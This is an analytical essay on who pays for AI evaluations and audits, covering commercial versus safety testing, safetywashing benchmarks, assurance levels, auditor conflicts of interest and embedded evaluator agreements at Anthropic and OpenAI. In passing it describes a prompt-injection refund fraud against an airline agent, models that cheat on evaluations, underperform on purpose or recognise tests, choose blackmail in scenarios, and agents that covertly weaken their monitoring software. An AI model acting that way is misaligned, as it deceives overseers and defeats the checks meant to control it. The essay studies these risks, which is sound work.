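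| Bias | Does a hiring tool pass over older applicants? | Employers, banks and software vendors, because of discrimination law |
| Data leaks | Can one customer get a chatbot to reveal another's records? | Firms that hold personal data, because contracts and customers demand it |
| Misuse and manipulated inputs | Can a hidden instruction in an email make an agent pay out money? | Firms that deploy agents, because they lose the money, and developers, because they fear for their reputation |
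| Compliance records | Has the firm documented who approves a new model? | Firms that want a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, because buyers ask for it |

Safety researchers care about these faults too, but they also ask questions that have few commercial buyers.

| Safety question | Example | Who pays, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Could the model help a novice make a biological weapon? | Governments and donors, to protect the public, and developers, whose own safety policies promise such tests |
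| Covert pursuit of other goals | Does an agent that maintains software quietly weaken the program that monitors it? | Mostly donors and developers, because the agent's ordinary work may look fine |
| Behaviour when the model recognises a test | Does it refuse dangerous requests only when they look like a test? | Mostly donors and developers, because the answer affects how far they can trust other tests |
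| Risks from internal use before release | Could an unreleased model break into outside systems? | Mostly donors, while developers provide access |

Donors can provide substantial funding. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to a joint project of the research institute RAND and the evaluator METR. RAND (2024) describes plans to test each new generation of frontier models before release and to share the resulting tools with other researchers.

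### Where the same test serves both

Some tests serve both companies and safety researchers, for example those that measure resistance to manipulated inputs. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent reads passengers' emails and can issue refunds. A fraudster might hide an instruction in an email that tells the agent to refund $500. Testers send 1,000 such emails and 20 work, a success rate of 2%. The airline adds safeguards, which cut the rate to 0.2%. If fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year, the airline's annual losses fall from $100,000 to $10,000, so it would gladly pay $50,000 for the tests and safeguards. Safety researchers benefit too, because the same weakness could let an attacker take over an agent with far more dangerous tools.

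The airline has little reason to go further, since it could save at most another $10,000 a year. A researcher who studies requests for help with a biological weapon would go further, because one successful attempt may be all an attacker needs. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Good results on manipulated inputs are also weak evidence of whether an agent will help a criminal who asks openly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) on models released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks for it. Among the 18 models with valid results on these two benchmarks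 and a third, GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm and second to last on InjecAgent. An airline that chose the model most resistant to planted instructions could end up with one that readily helps with crimes.

AgentHarm agreed much better with a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The rank correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, after adjusting for their general knowledge. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) The uncertainty interval was 0.17 to 0.97, and the researchers ran each model only once per benchmark. Even so, the correlation suggests that when a customer pays for tests of harmful requests, those tests are also useful to safety researchers.

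#### The reliability of agents

Coval, a start-up that tests voice agents, offers a different kind of overlap. It raised $28 million in June 2026 to find agents' faults before real callers encounter them, as Dina (2026) reports in *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*. Coval simulates calls and checks for delays, transcription errors and failures to complete a task. Its founder, Brooke Hopkins, previously built evaluation systems for self-driving cars at Waymo, and SVDaily's *Coval Scores $28 Million Series A* (2026) presents the simulations as an extension of that work. The article reads much like a press release, but the methods plausibly carry over, since testers of voice agents and self-driving cars both need to create rare situations cheaply and without hurting anyone.

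Safety researchers want reliable agents too. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and permanently deletes a hospital's records does serious harm without any hidden aim. But reliability also makes an agent better at harmful tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, whether the task is booking a trip or breaking into a bank. A customer would welcome that improvement, but a safety researcher would also want to know which harmful tasks the agent can now complete.

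### A question no deploying firm would pay to answer

A developer might use a new model inside the company for six months before releasing it. If the model's work includes writing code for the software that monitors it, could it weaken that software without anyone noticing?

A hospital that uses one of the developer's older models has no commercial reason to pay for the answer. It wouldn't learn from the answer how well its own system ranks patients, and the new model may never go on sale. If the new model did escape its controls, the hospital would suffer along with everyone else, including firms that buy from rival developers. The hospital also couldn't run the test, because it has no access to the developer's internal systems.

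METR does study such questions. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes METR's 2026 risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which considered whether agents could run in ways their developers did not intend. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information.

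A subtler problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. A hospital can partly get round this by running a triage model silently alongside its nurses and comparing its behaviour there with its test results. A researcher who wants to know whether a model would help somebody start an epidemic can't wait to see what it does in real use, so they need a way to tell whether it is behaving well only because it has noticed the test. Few commercial customers need this as badly.

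### Audits for safety and audits for buyers

Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for auditing frontier developers. Audits could make AI safer and more secure, and they could give businesses and investors more confidence to use and fund it. They think the two aims often call for similar audits, but sometimes for a different emphasis or design.

One likely difference is that commercial testing depends more on publishing results. If an auditor privately tells a developer about a fault and the developer fixes it, the public is safer, but buyers gain confidence only if they can see a result.

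Another concerns what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate audit of one product can give a false picture of the company:

- The developer may have riskier models elsewhere, such as an internal version with fewer safeguards.
- It may change the product's settings after the audit, for instance by giving the model a new tool.
- Safe parts may become unsafe in combination, as when an agent splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.
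- The public product may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

Customers have reason to care about changed settings and unsafe combinations, because both affect the product they use. They have much less reason to care about riskier internal models or stolen weights, which mostly threaten other people, so an audit designed for customers is likely to neglect these risks.

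#### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so after an audit at a high level, the auditor could be very confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
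|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mainly one system, through its programming interface, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Several systems in more depth, internal records, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
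| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the developer's own tests, confirm that staff followed the release procedure, and look for signs that a model had deliberately done badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The auditor could expect to find most concealment only at AAL-3. AAL-4 is meant for situations where even a suspicious rival must be able to trust the result, such as an agreement between the United States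 and China.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 the two highest levels were not yet feasible, and the proposal gave early and late 2027 as hoped-for dates for them.

AAL-1 is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. A company choosing a customer-service model could reasonably be satisfied with AAL-1, but answering the question about the unreleased model requires at least AAL-2 and probably AAL-3. The largest developers could easily afford any of these sums. The cost probably deters them less than having to show outsiders their trade secrets and, perhaps, leaving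 findings that a court could later demand.

### Safetywashing

A developer can also pay for a safety test and learn very little about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. Larger models score better on most tests, so if a "safety" test is one of them, a developer can report progress on safety just by building a larger model.

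To see which tests allow this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, with results arranged so that higher meant safer.

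| Safety benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of systems more able than people, by way of long reading passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that get round refusals | −0.31 |
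| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability more closely than many of them did. Overall, Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The negative correlations are more worrying for safety, because more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks.

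The choice of metric can matter as much as what is being tested. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a model like this with accuracy p has a Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is about 0.05 for the first and 0.24 for the second. The score makes the more accurate model appear five times better at judging its own uncertainty. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with calibration measured by the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure that removes this effect.

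The study also helps show where outside money is needed. Developers already have a commercial reason to improve any safety property that comes with general ability. Donors who care about safety can do more by funding work on properties that stay the same or get worse as models improve.

#### How well the finding holds up

A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are safer. The study objects to calling this progress in safety research, since it would have happened anyway.

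The correlations are also less precise than they look. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40, the study's upper limit for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Related models also tend to get similar scores, which widens the range further. In a sample of seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and a test of whether models recognise harmless behaviour as harmless (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they used 18 models (0.02).

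A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues' (2024) summary of the study, pointed out that the paper also relied on a "slope" it never defined. The slope matters because two tests can be equally correlated with capability but offer very different opportunities for safetywashing. If every model scores between 80% and 82%, a developer has little improvement to advertise, even if the correlation is perfect. One of the researchers agreed that the argument would be clearer in terms of how much scores vary between models.

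Later work mostly supports the warning. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently, so a test that doesn't just track capability may still not measure what its name suggests. They also examined BBQ, a popular bias benchmark. A typical BBQ question describes an old and a young person and asks which of them struggled with a phone. A model shows bias if it picks the old person when the passage doesn't give the answer, but when the passage does, the model only has to read carefully. The 2024 study had found that scores on the careful-reading questions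 had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Desai and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

A model can also outscore others on a safety benchmark without making any judgement. In R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. They also found that models with more general knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but to choose blackmail or leaks more often in fictional scenarios (general knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding them). If that pattern held in larger samples, a company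 that picked the most capable agent would tend to get one that behaved worse in such situations.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict. Customers or regulators who asked specifically for safety could therefore get it, but they would need a test that measured it.

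### Does commercial demand help safety research?

The optimistic argument is that paying customers support safety research indirectly. Researchers can use methods developed for these customers to study safety, the customers' fees pay for staff and tools, and testers carry what they learn from one client to the next.

#### Methods

Methods can move between fields. Coval, for example, borrowed from self-driving cars. Vals AI earns its money mainly from tests of legal, financial and programming work, but it now also tests models on biosecurity and on applying the Geneva Conventions, according to Inc. Russia. Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar en evaluación* also lists tests of recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

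Commercial testing methods are harder to apply to safety research when nobody can check whether an answer is right. Coval can check whether a voice agent booked the correct appointment. A model that covertly pursued another goal might book every appointment correctly, so more simulated calls wouldn't expose it. Commercial methods therefore help most with accidents and misuse, and least with deception by the model.

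Commercial testers may also turn their methods into training material. A test consists of tasks and a way to score the answers, and a developer can use the same tasks and scoring to train a model by rewarding good answers. Scale AI, some of whose staff helped create the MASK honesty benchmark, sells training data to AI developers. A company that both tests models and sells training data can make good use of what it knows about models' weaknesses, but it might also sell training tasks that resemble its own tests. Suppose a developer buys tasks similar to 100 of the 500 questions in a test, and the model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on those 100 but stays at 50% on the rest. Its overall score rises from 50% to 58%, though it has improved only at the kind of task it practised.

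#### Staff and tools

Vals' revenue rose eightfold compared with 2025, according to Inc. Russia, and has probably helped to pay for the growth in its staff. The effect on safety research depends on whether money or people are scarcer.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said its problem was finding researchers rather than funding. METR had around 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. If only 100 people can design good tests of dangerous abilities, and commercial evaluators hire 30 of them to test legal assistants, 70 are left for safety research, however much funding it has. Over time, commercial jobs could train more such people, some of whom would move to safety work. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. AI developers probably draw away more researchers than testing start-ups do.

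A start-up's tools can also disappear when another company takes it over. Humanloop, which sold software for evaluating language models, closed its service in 2025 when its team joined Anthropic. Its staff may well do more for safety at a frontier developer, but Anthropic's rivals lost a supplier and the public lost a potential outside examiner. Cisco's 2024 purchase of the testing company Robust Intelligence was less of a loss in this respect, because Cisco sells security products to other companies and can offer the tests to many more customers.

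#### Findings

Testers can spread what they learn without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several developers to notice common problems and pass on good practices. British and American government testers have already found safety problems in frontier models, and the developers corrected them before release.

But contracts for testing frontier models are usually confidential, and developers can often influence what evaluators publish, which limits what testers can pass on. In October 2026 Anthropic set up three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish, while METR, in the highest, does not, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

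Even an evaluator that publishes its scores may keep its questions secret. Vals does so for a good reason, since developers could otherwise train models on the answers. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the test. Wang and colleagues could find the flaw in R-Judge because they had its records and scoring code. A similar flaw in a private test might last for years. Evaluators could reduce this problem by letting an independent statistician inspect the private questions, or by publishing old questions after replacing them.

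The claim about methods is the best supported of the three. Revenue helps less than it appears to while skilled people are scarce, and testers can share findings only as far as their contracts allow.

### What the evaluators live on

| Organisation | Type | Money | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit evaluator | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Donors |
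| Vals AI | For-profit evaluator | $40 million in August 2026 | Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz |
| Coval | For-profit tester of voice and chat agents | $28 million in June 2026 | Investors led by Norwest |
| AVERI | Non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier developers | $7.5 million | Mainly donors |

METR, the best-known safety evaluator, has more funding than its commercial counterparts Vals and Coval combined. AVERI, where Brundage works, has far less, but it studies how auditors should work and does not carry out large audits itself. METR is exceptional among non-profits, so its budget is a poor guide to what smaller ones can afford.

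These sums are not directly comparable because METR may spend the money its donors have promised over several years. If each of its 35 employees cost $700,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $71 million would last about three years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to $142 million a year, which assumes METR will keep raising money at the same pace.

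Vals' investors will want their stake to become worth much more than they paid for it, so the company has to find many more customers. METR can spend its money on questions that no customer will ever pay to have answered, but it has to persuade donors again when the money runs out, whereas a profitable company can keep going without donors.

### For and against for-profit evaluators

For-profit evaluators can grow quickly because revenue from many customers lets them hire engineers, build reliable software and offer it to thousands of businesses that no charity would test for free. They can also become less dependent on any one client. If five developers each provide 16% of an evaluator's revenue, losing one after a harsh report would hurt badly. If the evaluator adds enough business customers to cut each developer's share to 4%, it can be much stricter because losing one would do less damage.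 Brundage and colleagues want both for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly because the field needs to grow fast.

The main objection is that evaluators tend to study what clients will pay for, and may be gentle with the clients who pay most. Vals charges the developers whose models it tests. Its co-founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares this to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because no single student provides a noticeable share of the College Board's income, while one of the few frontier developers could easily provide a large share of an evaluator's. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

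Non-profit evaluators can also have financial ties to AI developers. METR says it refuses funding from developers, though they give it substantial free use of their models for testing. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR also has an indirect conflict of interest because it is partly funded with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a philanthropist who has held shares in Anthropic. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Even if METR did receive money from Moskovitz, this wouldn't show that the money had influenced its findings. But a donor who holds shares in a developer creates a weaker version of the problem that critics see in for-profit evaluators, and disclosure would help readers judge both.

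An evaluator's legal form probably matters less than who pays for a particular test and who is allowed to publish the result. Vals, a for-profit company, has started to offer evaluations to American federal agencies. If an agency paid Vals to study how developers use unreleased models, and required the developers to cooperate, Vals would have as much reason to do that work as to test an AI legal assistant.

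## Auditors paid or admitted by the company they examine

In most commercial AI auditing, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to describe faults gently, because a harsh report could lose it next year's fee. The company can also avoid auditors known for harsh reports. An evaluator that takes no fee has a similar incentive if it needs the company's permission to see models, staff and records.

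### When it pays to soften a report

An auditor who cares only about money gains by softening a report when

d × V > q × R.

V is the profit the auditor expects from the client in future years, and d is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client. q is the chance that somebody exposes a softened report, and R is what the exposure would cost the auditor in penalties and lost business.

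Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profit to an auditor, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Softening the report is then worth $1 million. If exposure would cost the auditor $10 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected cost is $500,000, so the auditor softens the report. If someone other than the client appointed and paid the auditor, a harsh report would add almost nothing to the chance of losing the work, and softening it would gain almost nothing. If a regulator instead rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 20%, softening would cost an expected $2 million, and the auditor would report honestly even though the client still paid.

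Many auditors care about being right as well as about money, but a company that can choose its auditor can get a lenient audit without corrupting anyone. Suppose eight of the ten auditors in a market always report what they find and two are lenient. If the companies with the most to hide hire the lenient two, the honesty of the other eight has no effect on those companies.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

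The best evidence on this conflict comes from Indian factories. Certain polluting plants in Gujarat must send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

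The researchers made several changes at once for the treated plants. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians revisit a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

The researchers sent their own teams to measure pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly at the treated plants, so the reform changed how individual auditors behaved and didn't just replace dishonest ones.

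Average pollution at the treated plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest drop relative to how widely plants' readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every treated plant got random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. In the formula, the first two lower d and the rechecks raise q, and either could account for the improvement. The accuracy bonus started later, but its effect is also hard to separate, because by then auditors had had a year to learn that the rechecks were real. A government that copied only the central payment might therefore get a much weaker result.

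The incentives found in Gujarat should apply to AI auditing better than the figures do. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit. A conclusion that a model doesn't covertly work against its developer is much harder to recheck, because a second team might use different methods and honestly disagree, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant. But many of the staff at today's non-profit AI evaluators took the job because they worry about AI, so there is no reason to assume that their reports are as unreliable as those in Gujarat.

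### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies at first sold ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between these dates to study 797 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds with higher likely fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from being generous.

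S&P chose when to switch, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But the comparison with Moody's largely rules out the possibility that bonds in general became safer, and the pattern across bonds is what a conflict of interest would produce.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied a rating agency's assessments of over 900 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. The agency's mathematical model calculated how much of each bundle deserved the top rating, AAA. Its analysts usually gave that rating to a larger share than the model supported, and the bundles with the largest upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The study shows that the agency was generous in the part of the work that relied on judgement, but it doesn't prove that fees caused the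 adjustments.

This is a bad sign for AI, because an AI audit relies on judgement much more than a bond rating does. Two auditors can agree that a model attempted to disable a monitor in 3 of 10,000 test runs and disagree about whether that is alarming. The market for auditing frontier developers also has only a few large clients, as the market for rating mortgage securities did. Investors eventually find out which bond ratings were wrong, because bonds default or get repaid, but no one may ever find out whether a developer was right to claim that no model has tried to subvert its controls.

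### Factory audits and Arthur Andersen

Clothing brands and other large buyers use outside auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. *The Integrity of Private Third-party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel, 2016) describes an analysis of thousands of such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had been to the factory before.

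Both findings could have innocent explanations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may fix its problems between visits. The second finding is still relevant to evaluators who work inside an AI company. After months of sharing an office with the company's researchers, an evaluator knows where to look for problems but may find it harder to write something that embarrasses them.

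Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, is the best-known case of an examiner with a conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron and decided to keep it, noting that its fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen removed him from Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen had destroyed many Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business.

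Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. On those figures, the firm had more reason to protect its reputation than to please one client. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on it far more than the firm did. An AI evaluator with many clients could have the same problem if the team that examines one developer has no other clients. The Andersen case helps explain how auditors can give way to a client, but a single scandal can't show how often they do.

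### The terms of embedded assessments

After the breaches and pledges of 2026, AI developers began letting outside evaluators work temporarily in their offices with access to non-public material. These embedded assessments replace some of the older tests that evaluators ran from outside, often on a finished model shortly before release. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes difficult negotiations beforehand, in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

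The table compares four of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the evaluator? | METR's donors | Anthropic | Unclear | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and safeguards | Four claims agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training |
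| Access | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors | More limited than METR's at first | Six staff for four months, for agreed models, periods and questions | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Staff interviews | METR proposed private interviews, but the final terms are unclear | Unclear | Employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others | Not among the published terms |
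| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Unclear | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | More limited than METR's at first | Two reports, with restrictions on what staff say in conversation | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |

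Transluce's six-week examination would probably count as AAL-1 on the scale of AI Assurance Levels, while Apollo's four-month examination would fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR could examine Anthropic more deeply if its access lasts, although it still cannot see customer data, privileged legal material or the architecture of the models.

#### Who chooses the questions

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that quotes the announcements at length, lists the four claims Apollo checks in its search for models that covertly work against OpenAI. They are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it while in use inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Safety researchers badly want to know whether these claims hold, but OpenAI still had to agree to this list.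 OpenAI can also withhold material on the grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

OpenAI's agreement with METR gives the evaluator more freedom but a narrower scope. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR decides what to investigate within that run and how. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR also plans to check whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour, though the two were still discussing the scope of that assessment. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment of the training run was less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR's report could be accurate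 and still miss worse behaviour if it arose in a smaller run.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and they will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In the terms of the first section, OpenAI is testing to learn, which could do more for safety than another public report but gives outsiders little assurance. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire's owners might one day sell to OpenAI, Goodfire has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with it. However, refusing such a large offer is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

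#### What the evaluators can publish

Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, but it would be a serious problem if OpenAI used it to keep out a known critic, as Enron got rid of Carl Bass.

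The restriction on internal-only models could matter most, because an unreleased model might be able to quietly weaken the software that monitors it, as discussed in the previous section. Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased model, but it can't tell the public what it finds. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is much better than nothing, since the committee oversees safety at the company, but regulators and rival developers won't learn the result either.

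Apollo faces a different restriction. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in August. Apollo can report this if it has logs that show it. Without the logs, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can be wrong about what other teams did, but it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm a claim that would embarrass it.

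Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The headline finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

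Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that details of what was speeding up the work were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument about speed is a good one, but it applies to almost exactly the information that Anthropic would want to keep from rivals anyway, so a reader can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. McCandlish also said that this assessment was separate from the embedded programme, whose terms allow only narrower redactions. METR's first report under those terms should show how much difference they make.

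#### Faculty and Accenture

Among the embedded evaluators, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is the clearest case of an auditor paid by the company it examines. CNBC reports that Anthropic funds Faculty's work directly, citing the importance and urgency of the task, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. The sums could be large, since OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

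Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025, before Faculty took on the evaluations. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial part, since it earns around $70 billion a year, and Andersen would have met it too. But the size of the parent company offers little protection if the people who evaluate Claude answer to managers whose income depends on selling it.

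### The promise of employee-level access

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI's systems. The November agreements give them much less access than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives the critics' case. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI has given each assessor different terms, with very different amounts of time and access.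 (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as it discloses.)

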